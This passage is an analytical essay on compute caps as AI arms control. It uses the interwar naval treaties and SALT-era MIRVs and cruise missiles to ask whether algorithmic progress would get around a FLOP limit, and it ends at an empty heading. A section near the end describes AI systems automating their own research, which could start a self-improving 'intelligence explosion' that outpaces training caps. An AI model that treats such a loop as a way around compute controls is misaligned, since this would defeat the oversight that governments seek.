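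Total spending is a better test, because it includes money that moved into any type of ship. TIME reported that American naval spending had stayed at about $320 million a year for five years. Hoffman puts spending after the treaty at one-sixth of its 1918 level and says it stayed near there until 1934. The fall from 1918 is mostly demobilisation, but the flat spending afterwards does not suggest an all-out race. Navies did compete in building cruisers, but on much smaller budgets than the admirals had planned for.

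### The historians' verdicts

Charles Fairbanks and Abram Shulsky, in *From "Arms Control" to Arms Reductions* (1987), used the naval treaties to warn nuclear negotiators that limiting one weapon can shift the competition to others. Robert Kaufman's *Arms Control during the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) focuses more on how the treaties affected the balance of power. He argues that the treaties held back the United States more than Japan, whose government was willing to build up to its limits and then abandon them.

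The Washington treaty's ten-year break in battleship building worked. Apart from Nelson and Rodney, which the treaty allowed, none of the five powers began a battleship until France laid down the Dunkerque in December 1932. Krepon, writing in Arms Control Wonk, agrees that the treaty "re-channeled the competition" into heavy cruisers and submarines, but he goes too far in calling the break a fiction.

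Krepon sides with the treaties' defenders on American weakness. He cites Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930 and later wrote that Congress and the president had held back shipbuilding with public support. In 1936, the United States planned to reach the strength allowed by the treaties only in 1942. This is strong evidence against the claim that the ceilings left the country unprepared, because a ceiling cannot stop a country well below it from building. Kaufman's side can answer that the treaties made Americans complacent, which is harder to test.

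Hoffman blames the cruiser race on the lack of a limit on total cruiser tonnage. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers built or building, against 155,000 for the United States, and he argues that the ceilings of 1930 kept the gap from widening. In 1930 and 1931 Japanese construction fell to its lowest level since the First World War, though he acknowledges that the Japanese government was also trying to save money. He also thinks substitution helped the US Navy in one way, because the 1922 treaty allowed it to convert two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga at a time when its senior officers ranked carriers below battleships.

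Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) gives more weight to politics. She argues that the Washington settlement ended a dangerous rivalry because it dealt with disputes in the Pacific as well as with ships, and that it later failed because that political agreement broke down. Her explanation fits Japan's departure better than it fits the cruiser race, which began while relations were still fairly good.

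Hall concludes that the treaties did not halt naval rivalry, and that their breakdown exposed the weakness of limiting only some kinds of ship. He also explains why wider limits could not be achieved in 1922. France had already struggled to accept its battleship ceiling, and Britain would not let other countries' fleets determine how many cruisers it had. If Hughes had insisted on a total limit for cruisers, he might well have lost the battleship agreement too. Because the agreement had no such limit, cruiser building continued for eight years before the three largest navies agreed on one.

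## Multiple warheads and cruise missiles under the launcher cap

The United States and the Soviet Union got around the 1972 SALT I ceiling by putting several warheads on each missile, whereas the naval powers had used a different weapon, the cruiser, to evade theirs. SALT I capped launchers because satellites could count them, and the number of warheads multiplied while the number of launchers barely changed.

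### How one missile becomes several

A long-range missile burns its main engines for a few minutes and then coasts. On a MIRVed missile, the last part to separate is a small powered stage, usually called the bus, that carries the warheads. The bus adjusts its speed and direction, releases a warhead towards one target, then adjusts again for the next. The targets can be hundreds of kilometres apart. Some older missiles carried three warheads without this steering, so all three fell around one target, and analysts often count the three as one warhead.

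Splitting a missile's load among several warheads wastes little of its destructive power, because the area that a nuclear explosion devastates grows only as about the two-thirds power of its energy. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008), drawing on a Soviet official's papers, lists two loads for one version of the Soviet SS-18, either a single 20-megaton warhead or ten of 0.5 megatons each. The ten have a quarter of the energy, but together they would devastate about 85 per cent as much ground, at ten separate places.

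MIRVs also reduced the number of missiles needed for a surprise attack on an opponent's silos. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker can target only 500 silos, but with ten per missile, 200 missiles are enough for all 1,000. *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977) reports that scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research body, raised this objection to MIRVs as early as 1962.

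### Launchers and warheads, 1970 to 1986

The next table counts missile launchers and long-range bombers together. All figures are rounded American estimates.

| Date | US launchers and bombers | US warheads | US warheads per launcher | Soviet launchers and bombers | Soviet warheads | Soviet warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1970 | 2,260 | 4,000 | 1.8 | 1,900 | 1,800 | about 1 |
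| Mid-1972 | 2,160 | 5,700 | 2.6 | 2,200 | 2,500 | 1.1 |
| End of 1980 | 1,980 | 9,000 | 4.5 | 2,500 | 7,000 | 2.8 |
| 1986 | 1,900 | 11,000 | 5.8 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 4.0 |

The warhead totals up to 1980 come from the Pentagon. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, note that the Pentagon's totals are always lower than their own, partly because it did not want to reveal how many bombs its aircraft would carry. The Reagan administration stopped publishing the comparison, so the 1986 row uses independent estimates. These count bomber weapons more fully, so the change of source slightly exaggerates the last American increase. The Soviet numbers are less certain, because outsiders usually assumed that each missile carried as many warheads as its type could.

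Podvig's table of Soviet land-based missiles shows the effect of MIRVs without the complication of bombers. The Soviet Union had 1,416 of these missiles in 1976 and 1,398 in 1980, while the number of warheads on them rose from about 2,500 to about 5,450, counting three warheads aimed at one target as one.

### Why SALT I left MIRVs out

President Lyndon Johnson approved the American MIRV programme in January 1965, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The first flight test took place on 16 August 1968, more than a year before the SALT talks opened. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses American archives to trace how the chance to ban MIRVs was then lost.

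Each side could watch the other's flight tests but could not look inside its nose cones, so a ban on MIRVs would work only if the two governments agreed to stop testing before either had tested enough to rely on them. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of MIRVed land-based missiles and had scheduled 21 more over the next year.

Gerard Smith, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the SALT delegation, proposed that both sides "stop where we are" by freezing launchers and banning both MIRVs and missile defences. He warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency pointed out that 400 Soviet heavy missiles with eight warheads each could aim 3,200 warheads at American silos. It expected such missiles by 1978, but the Soviet Union deployed its first in 1974.

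President Richard Nixon would not let Smith present the plan. But the Senate voted 72 to 6 in 1970 for a halt to new deployments, so the administration needed to offer something. That April it proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspection, that still allowed production. The Soviet delegation replied with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and did not include inspection. Each side's proposal protected its own programme. The United States was close to finishing its tests and could have kept making MIRVs for storage under its plan, while the Soviet Union had not begun testing and could have caught up under its own.

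Kieninger argues that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, included inspections in the proposed ban because he knew Moscow would refuse them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff maintained that a ban needed inspections, but Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought American intelligence could monitor one without them. The documents are strong evidence about the White House's motives, but they cannot show whether Moscow would have accepted a test ban without inspections, because nobody offered it one. The United States finished its tests that summer, and a test ban after that would have locked in its lead.

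### Limits on warheads per missile in SALT II

Soviet engineers began testing MIRVs in 1973, and Kissinger changed his mind. In April he wrote to Nixon that unlimited MIRVs would greatly strengthen the Soviet position. In May he proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, while the United States kept the ones it had deployed. In private he called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". Brezhnev rejected the proposal.

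SALT II kept the Vladivostok ceiling of 1,320 but widened it to cover bombers with long-range cruise missiles as well as MIRVed missiles. Within that ceiling, each side could have at most 1,200 MIRVed missiles, at most 820 of them land-based. The two sides also limited each existing type of land-based missile to the most warheads it had carried in tests. For the Soviet Union this meant four on the SS-17, six on the SS-19 and ten on the SS-18.

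*Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*, a polemic against the treaty by the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, used these limits to calculate a maximum of 6,152 warheads on Soviet land-based MIRVed missiles, based on 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each and 512 SS-19s with six. By Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, 360 SS-19s and 150 SS-17s in 1986, carrying about 5,500 MIRV warheads. The total of 818 missiles was just within the limit of 820, even though the United States never ratified the treaty.

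### Cruise missiles

Cruise missiles fly low enough to escape many radars. By the mid-1970s American engineers could build one about six metres long that flew some 2,500 kilometres and corrected its course by comparing the ground below with a stored map. SALT I did not cover cruise missiles. In 1975 the Soviet Union wanted to ban them from ships and submarines. In a draft from that November, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the United States struck out the ban and accepted only that aircraft carrying them should be heavy bombers.

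SALT II brought cruise missiles on aircraft partly under the ceiling. A bomber carrying cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres counted as one toward the limit of 1,320, just as a MIRVed missile did. An existing bomber could carry up to twenty, so a side with the full 1,200 MIRVed missiles still had room for 120 bombers carrying 2,400 cruise missiles. A protocol to the treaty barred both sides from deploying cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres on land or at sea, but it allowed testing and expired at the end of 1981. American missiles of this kind were not ready before then, so the protocol delayed very little.

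The United States put its first long-range cruise missiles on B-52s in 1982 and had 1,600 by the end of 1989, according to Norris and Cochran. It placed others in Western Europe and on ships and submarines. The Soviet Union deployed a similar air-launched missile in 1984, so the American lead lasted only a few years, as it had with MIRVs.

### What the cap caused

Most of the growth in MIRVs would have happened without SALT I. The American programme was seven years old when Nixon signed the agreement. According to Atomic Archive, the United States had stopped adding missile launchers in 1967, so it did not turn to MIRVs because of the ceiling. The Soviet Union started work on the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 in 1969 and 1970, after a dispute among its leaders, known as the "small civil war", over whether to keep vulnerable missiles useful mainly for a first strike or build ones that could survive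 an attack.

Both sides went on deploying MIRVs after the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had removed most of the original reason for them, which was to overwhelm missile defences. The treaty, which the two countries signed on the same day as the Interim Agreement, restricted each side to two missile-defence sites.

The cap probably affected where the Soviet Union put its new missiles. The Soviet Union stopped adding silos and replaced the old missiles in existing ones. Without the agreement it might have had both MIRVs and more silos, in which case its warhead total, though it still rose, was lower than it would have been without the cap.

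The case for substitution is stronger for cruise missiles. In June 1972, within weeks of the signing of SALT I, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Congress for money for new strategic programmes, including the development of a long-range cruise missile for submarines. Michael Krepon, writing in Arms Control Wonk (2018), describes a pattern in which treaties usually set off spending sprees, partly to win Senate votes and partly to exploit loopholes or counter a rival who might. The engines, guidance and small warheads came from earlier work, however, so SALT I gave the cruise missile programme a reason and a political opening but not its technology.

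### The cap as a failure

Critics in the 1970s judged the ceilings by the threat to American silos. *The Nitze Scenario* describes the fear of Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator, that the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike. A common estimate was that as few as 210 Soviet missiles could destroy about 90 per cent of them. This is consistent with 210 SS-18s carrying 2,100 warheads, about two for each American silo. In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time in 1983, Kissinger conceded that SALT II was flawed because the negotiators had kept counting missiles and bombers while warheads multiplied. He said little about his own part in leaving MIRVs unrestricted.

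The economist Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, made a broader criticism in *Foreign Affairs* in the winter of 1985–86. Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013) quotes him at length. Schelling thought the negotiations on offensive weapons had been "mostly mindless", because interest had shifted from the character of weapons to their numbers. He saw no good reason, apart from cost, to prefer smaller numbers as such. He wanted each side to have weapons that could survive an attack and retaliate but could not destroy the other side's weapons first. A missile with ten accurate warheads in a fixed silo fails on both counts, because it threatens several enemy missiles and is a tempting target. Schelling also complained that the talks often seemed to drive the arms race, as each side matched the other's weapons whether or not it needed them.

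The growth in warheads supports this reading, but the first-strike threat is weaker evidence than it seemed. Podvig found that American intelligence put the error of improved Soviet missiles at about 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet tests showed 350 to 400 metres. He estimated that the Soviet force in 1991 had barely reached the capability American analysts had attributed to it a decade earlier. Schelling's view of the 1972 SALT I agreements also complicates this reading. Cameron (2020) explains in *What History Can Teach* that Schelling thought well of the agreements and believed that arms control went wrong afterwards. But the agreements themselves did not limit MIRVs.

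### The cap as a way to steer competition

Some historians now think the purpose was to leave technology free. John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that states often use negotiations to pursue an advantage. His later book on SALT, *Competitive Arms Control*, says that Nixon, Kissinger and Laird used the talks to move nuclear competition into areas where the United States was stronger. Brendan Rittenhouse Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), rejects the theory that rivals have no reason to compete once each can survive an attack and retaliate. He argues that American leaders combined competition with agreements designed to favour the United States.

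The best evidence is Kissinger's statement to senators in June 1972 that the Interim Agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States had a significant advantage. The blocked MIRV ban and the deleted ban on cruise missiles fit this account. Cameron adds another motive, that a technical edge reassured sceptics in Congress and allies who relied on American protection. George Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, accuses Green of attacking a straw man, though he finds the archival research revealing.

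An intention to steer competition does not prove that the plan was coherent or successful. Weeks before the summit, Nixon told Kissinger that he couldn't care less about SALT, and within a year Kissinger was trying to limit Soviet MIRVs. By 1986 the Soviet Union had narrowed the American lead in warheads from more than two to one to about 10 percent.

Maurer has since drawn advice from this history in a study for NPEC, an American think tank. *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, NPEC's introduction to the study, gives as his first rule that Washington should not limit technologies in which it has a decisive advantage. A government confident of its lead in algorithms might apply this rule to compute and accept a cap on FLOP for the same reason that Nixon accepted a cap on launchers. Its rivals could suspect this and refuse, or sign and try to catch up in algorithms.

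### The cap as a partial success

The ceilings did make some numbers predictable. The Soviet Union had 1,398 land-based missiles in 1980 and the same number in 1990. Its MIRVed missiles stayed within the SALT II limit, and the limits on warheads per type gave each side an upper bound on what the other could deploy. In the mid-1980s the Pentagon's *Soviet Military Power* estimated that the Soviet Union could deploy over 15,000 warheads by the mid-1990s within the SALT limits and over 20,000 if it violated them. Even an administration hostile to the treaty therefore thought the limits held back about 5,000 Soviet warheads.

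The Pentagon's forecasts were often too high, however. Some intelligence projections in the 1970s had the Soviet Union deploying 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles alone by the mid-1980s, but Podvig's figures give about 6,100 for 1986. The ceilings may explain part of the difference, but Soviet planners may never have wanted that many warheads.

Predictable missile numbers did not reassure Americans very much. The United States knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but its analysts argued about the missiles' accuracy, which SALT did not limit and satellite photographs could not show.

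## Algorithmic progress under a compute cap

A compute cap would limit one ingredient of an AI system and leave others alone, much as SALT I limited launchers but not the warheads on them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), progress in the most advanced systems depends on compute, on algorithms (the methods by which developers train and run a model) and on data. The history of cruisers and MIRVs therefore suggests an argument against the cap:

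1. A cap on compute leaves developers free to improve algorithms and data.
2. Developers who cannot use more compute put their effort there.
3. The resulting gains replace the compute they gave up.
4. The cap therefore fails to hold AI systems below a given level of ability.

Algorithms and data have clearly improved quickly, but researchers disagree about whether that pace would continue if compute stopped growing.

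### Effective compute

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of ability. If that amount falls by half, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is the compute used in a training run multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. A run of 10^24 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of 2025 has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP relative to 2025.

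The most cited estimate of algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of slightly less than three each year.

A later estimate is about twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then assumed this relation:

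ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family differ in size but share a training method. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get a year's improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)). The three families gave very different values of k, so the multiple could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

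MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls once some model has reached it. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 or 60 per year, depending on how the results are averaged. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares estimates of this kind and gives its own best guess.

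| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | Pre-training | about 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | about 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | All training | about 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | about 20 times | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are wide because developers often keep their training compute secret and tests go out of date within a year or two. Catch-up rates probably overstate how fast progress would be under a cap, because developers who are catching up can learn from larger models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its parent model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. But Epoch AI points out that distillation does not take a developer beyond the larger model's abilities. Developers under a cap could use it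 to approach the best existing models, but would then need some other source of progress.

### Three years under a cap of 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10^24 FLOP and its members leave the cap unchanged for three years. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a run at the cap will then have an effective compute of 10^24 × 3³ = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency rises sixfold every year, the run's effective compute will be 10^24 × 6³ = 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

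| Yearly gain | Effective compute of a capped run after three years | Time until a capped run matches 10^26 FLOP at the start | FLOP needed after three years to do what took 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 years | 4.6 × 10^21 |

The table uses 10^26 FLOP because *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that the leading models of 2025 were trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

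The last column would worry inspectors most. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring runs above 10^22 FLOP. With sixfold gains a year, a run that originally needed the full 10^24 FLOP would fall below that threshold within three years, and sixteen H100s could finish it in about three days.

Without a cap, compute would also grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, which would make them 125 times larger after three years. The cap would prevent that growth, however fast algorithms improved. Ho and colleagues built a scale on which leading models gained 0.55 points a year, and they estimate that algorithms alone would add about 0.3 points a year at fixed compute. By that estimate, freezing compute would cut the speed of progress by nearly half.

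These calculations assume that algorithms improve equally fast with or without a cap.

### What a FLOP cap leaves free

Whether algorithms stay free depends on the treaty. Miotti's draft limits compute only, while Scher and colleagues would also restrict research.

The effect of algorithmic progress also depends on whether a cap limits chips or FLOP. FlashAttention, a widely used technique, reorganises how a chip moves data in and out of memory and makes training two to four times as fast without reducing the number of operations. A developer could use it to train a better model under a cap on chips, but under a cap on FLOP the developer would mostly just finish the same run sooner.

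Gains from better data are harder to limit with a FLOP cap. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A tenfold yearly efficiency gain would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs do not look that different. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain came from data, as developers moved from raw web pages to filtered text and material written by other models. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Even a treaty that counted the compute used to generate synthetic data would miss the work of people who write or select training examples.

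### Whether a cap would redirect effort

AI companies already work hard on algorithms. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies often find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. Most of this work would happen even without a cap, just as the American MIRV programme began before SALT I.

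Evidence that scarcity increases work on efficiency comes mainly from DeepSeek, which US export controls had cut off from the best chips. Training its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performs about as well as V3 or worse. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that hardware controls cannot stop progress, though it acknowledges that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. The comparison does not show how much of the saving came from the shortage, because DeepSeek might have worked on efficiency anyway.

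A cap on the compute used in each run would make substitution easier than it was for the naval powers, which had to pay for new cruisers. AI companies already own their chips, and a cluster capable of one run of 10^27 FLOP could instead do a thousand runs of 10^24 FLOP, many of them experiments with new methods.

### Innovations that strict caps would have allowed

Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped draft the agreement by Scher and colleagues, studied how much compute researchers need to develop better algorithms. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including some from the earlier models they build on. For each one, he added up the FLOP of the experiments in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

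Many innovations took little compute. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, or 1/25,000 of a 10^24 FLOP cap. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, which researchers could test without training a whole model. But some of these nine needed many chips. The experiments for ZeRO, which divides a model's memory across chips, used hardware as fast as about fifty H100s.

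Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under two strict caps. One limited a researcher's total FLOP to the amount used to train GPT-2, and the other limited hardware to eight H100s. Each cap would have allowed about half of the innovations. He concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The compute used in these experiments grew about 2.5 times a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no compute. The combined speed of the hardware used grew 2.1 times a year, while chips became only about 1.3 times cheaper for the same performance, so researchers were spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and caps near those levels might start to slow research.

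The study may underestimate the compute needed, because published papers leave out failed experiments and researchers often have to test an idea again at a larger scale. It also excludes post-training and methods that companies keep secret. On the other hand, researchers short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. Barnett counts every innovation equally, so his result does not show how much of the efficiency gain came from the half that the caps would have allowed.

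### Gains that grow with scale

Sanderson and colleagues measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. They called an innovation compute-independent if it helped about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helped mainly in large runs. From published results, they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model processes each word. They classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent techniques each had a gain of less than 2 times.

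They also trained two small language models for 50,000 steps and compared each technique with an unchanged baseline. A figure below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (track word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
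| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares fewer pairs of words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query and sparse attention became more useful as the model grew, as the theory predicts, but never outperformed the baseline. The models were too small to show the large gains, so the evidence for those gains still comes from earlier papers. The supposedly compute-independent techniques also lost some of their advantage in the larger model.

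In their paper, the team stressed that progress would continue even if compute were frozen. Josephson, a co-author, later wrote that compute-dependent innovations accounted for perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain, and that "hardware and algorithms are complements". He expects limits on hardware to slow progress but not stop it.

The amounts of compute that these studies treat as large are often small compared with a proposed cap. In the experiments that introduced the transformer, the base model used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match an older system that needed 7.7 × 10^19. The benefits of mixture-of-experts designs are greatest above 10^23 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP per run would have left room to develop both. But it would rule out methods that become useful only above that level, and nobody knows how many exist.

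*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found stronger evidence that efficiency depends on scale. The earlier work by Ho, Besiroglu and others implied that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a 10-fold gain, or less than 100-fold after adding estimates from other papers. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

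They extrapolated this trend to the scale of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, two changes accounted for 88 per cent of it: the move to transformers, and a better rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and its training data. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from using a few good inventions at ever larger scale, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. If so, a cap would slow that progress. But their largest experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers more than four orders of magnitude.

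Other evidence suggests that efficiency can improve without more training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a general knowledge test, even though both used about the same training compute. Epoch AI calculates from such comparisons that efficiency rose 2 to 5 times a year. These comparisons come close to showing what happens under a fixed cap, although better data may explain much of the gain.

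### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if more of one makes the other more useful. Warheads were a good substitute for launchers, but algorithms and compute are partly complements, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model on this idea. In their model, the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency settles at

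growth of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experiment compute

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute for experiments stops growing, efficiency still improves, but at a slowing rate. With β set to 1 for illustration, efficiency would rise by the same amount each year instead of multiplying. Starting from a rate of three times a year, it would improve by 4.3 times over three years instead of 27. Starting from six, it would improve by 6.4 times instead of 216.

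They tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, the length of task a model could complete rose steadily with its training compute. This supports the link between compute and ability but does not test their assumption that experiments are what limits research.

In the model, a cap on each run has very different effects from a cap on a country's total compute. A total cap could freeze experiments as well as training, while a cap on each run would let experiments grow as long as each one stayed under the limit, so efficiency could keep rising quickly. Researchers could also test new methods at the largest scale allowed, so they would not need bigger experiments to find out what worked under the cap.

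### AI systems that do research

This could change if AI systems do much of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the number of research and engineering staff grows by about 23 per cent a year. A company can add AI researchers much faster by running more copies of a model. Whitfill and colleagues show that if research labour also contributes to progress, a rapid increase in labour can keep efficiency growing while compute for experiments stays flat.

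Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes an extreme case in which AI systems improve their own algorithms, and the improved systems then do still more research. If this loop accelerated without new hardware, hardware limits would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

The loop accelerates if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, because each round of improvement then leads to a larger one. If efficiency rises by less, the loop fades out. Epoch AI reports estimates on both sides of this threshold. After reviewing the evidence on scale, it considers an explosion less likely than it did before, because progress may still depend on growing compute, but it does not rule one out. Whitfill and colleagues exclude an explosion by assumption, so their forecasts are not evidence against one.

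A cap on training compute would not limit the compute used to run AI systems that do AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement focuses on training and that controlling how models are used would require more intrusive measures. They therefore want the agreement to take effect before developers build a model that can do much of this research. If developers already had such a model, they could run it on the chips the cap had freed from large training runs.

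### What a leaky cap still does

If better algorithms only partly make up for limited compute, AI ability rises more slowly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that a limit on training compute will not pause AI development, even if it is below what developers commonly use, because data and algorithms will keep improving. The cap could still delay development. In the example above, it takes between 2.6 and 4.2 years before a run capped at 10^24 FLOP can match an uncapped 10^26 FLOP run done at the start. It would take longer if the cap also slowed research.

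The delay would be less useful if progress came in jumps. If algorithmic efficiency tripled steadily each year, governments would have time to see that the cap was losing its effect. Ho, Besiroglu and others estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at that rate. Scher and colleagues worry that another such jump could come with little warning.

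The value of a delay depends on how people use it. A few extra years might be enough to develop better safety methods, but Scher and colleagues think the work could take decades. At the rates above, a fixed cap would not stay effective that long, so governments would have to lower it.

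## Direct limits on quality and new types

If better algorithms can make up for a cap on compute, negotiators could try to limit algorithmic improvements too. Arms control treaties limited improvements in weapons by capping the size of ships and guns, halting the building of new battleships, limiting the number of new missile types and, in one case, banning development.

### Battleships after 1922

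The Washington treaty's limits of 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns stopped navies from building ships they had already planned. Britain had ordered four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons and was designing battleships with 18-inch guns, and Japan had similar plans.

The treaty also barred new capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921, with a few exceptions. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan extended the halt to the end of 1936. A halt preserves differences in quality as well as numbers, and most of Britain's ships were older designs than the newest American and Japanese ones. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a site on naval history, the two battleships that Britain could still build removed this disadvantage.

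Navies could have got around the halt by rebuilding their old ships. The treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, therefore allowed rebuilding only for defence against aircraft and submarines, and only if it added no more than 3,000 tons to a ship. Navies could not change the side armour, or the number, calibre or "general type of mounting" of the main guns. As exceptions, France and Italy, which had the weakest ships, could thicken armour and fit larger guns.

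This rule did not mention engines. Japan gave the battlecruiser Haruna new boilers and turbines, which by 1935 had raised her speed from about 26 knots to about 30. From 1933 Italy rebuilt two old battleships with larger guns and engines that made them about five knots faster. The United States raised the maximum elevation of the guns on the Nevada and the Oklahoma from 15 degrees to 30, which added about 11,000 yards to their range. Britain had objected that such a change would alter the mounting, but the Americans disagreed.

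The halt applied to capital ships, the type admirals valued most, but left navies free to improve aircraft carriers, which eventually succeeded them. The treaty classed all existing carriers as experimental, so a navy could replace them at any age. It also let each power convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. According to a U.S. Navy history, this encouraged carrier conversions, perhaps unintentionally.

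### Quality limits without totals in 1936

The second London treaty did not limit the total size of each fleet, so its signatories no longer had to agree on a ratio. It limited the size of individual ships, and those limits were the same for every navy. This also suited Britain, which had many older ships that larger new ones would have outclassed.

In the UK Foreign Office text, the limit on carriers fell from 27,000 tons to 23,000. The parties agreed to begin no heavy cruisers before 1943, no light cruisers above 8,000 tons and no battleships below 17,500 tons. Together these rules banned any new fighting ship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons, except carriers. This guarded against designs that fell just outside a category, because a ship slightly stronger than a cruiser would have been in the banned range.

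Each government also had to announce its building programme every year and send the details of each ship to the others at least four months before laying the keel. The details included the ship's designed speed and horsepower, which the treaty did not limit. An important change to the design restarted the four-month period. The parties planned a conference for 1941 to consider whether battleships or their guns could be made smaller.

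The limits held for cruisers. None of the three signatories began another heavy cruiser before war broke out in 1939, and Britain designed its next large class of light cruisers to 8,000 tons. But the number of ships was no longer limited, and Britain laid down five battleships in 1937 alone. In the same year Japan, which had not signed, began the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The treaty allowed its parties to exceed the limits if a non-signatory did, and they soon used that right.

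### Modernising missiles under SALT I

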